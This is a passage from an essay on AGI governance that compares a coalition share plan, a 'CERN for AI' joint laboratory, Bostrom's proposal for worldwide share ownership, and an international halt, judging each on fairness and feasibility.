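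This would give America's allies real power, which Amodei's coalition leaves undefined. Most other countries would gain little. A tenth of the shares would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, with half of that divided equally and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, Azerbaijan would get about 0.03 percent, far below the 1 percent investment needed for a board seat. The note concedes that the plan is "unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to share control. The plan's main weakness is that the concessions needed to persuade Washington would leave it in charge of most decisions.

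A "CERN for AI", modeled on the physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments fund and run together, would be more equal than a national project. The European Commission used the comparison in February 2025 when it announced a fund for very large AI computing centers in Europe, although those centers would mainly help European companies and scientists. Bostrom (2025) grants in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a joint laboratory might be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to the great powers. The main weakness of a joint laboratory is security. CERN can publish its physics, but an AGI laboratory would have to keep its models secret while employing people from many countries, any of whom might be a spy. The laboratory also wouldn't stop companies or governments from running rival projects unless they agreed to give them up.

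Bostrom proposes letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in the companies that build AGI. The host government would still regulate the companies but would promise not to seize them. Some data centers could be abroad, and a group of countries could hold digital keys that let them jointly halt the computers if the host broke its promise. Rivals would then have a financial reason to want the project to succeed and less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

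Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than nationalization, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who aren't American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans owned the project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it would be 0.90 to 0.92 under worldwide share ownership.

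Both figures are close to complete inequality. The main weakness of the proposal is that influence would depend on wealth, even though people would face the risk of death regardless of wealth. The richest 1 percent own almost half the world's wealth, and the girl in Azerbaijan probably owns no shares. Bostrom replies that she would have even less influence under the realistic alternatives, and that governments or charities could buy shares for people like her. He also says he doesn't hold the proposal with "a very high level of conviction".

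Investors would also have to believe the host's promise. An administration that threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude on the government's terms would struggle to persuade Chinese shareholders that it would not interfere with a company that had AGI.

None of these three arrangements removes the risk of catastrophe. The international halt that Barnett and Scher prefer would reduce it most, and they list international legitimacy among its advantages. But a halt would also delay AGI's medical benefits, and the people who needed them would have as strong a claim to a say in the decision to halt as the girl in Azerbaijan has to a say in the decision to race.
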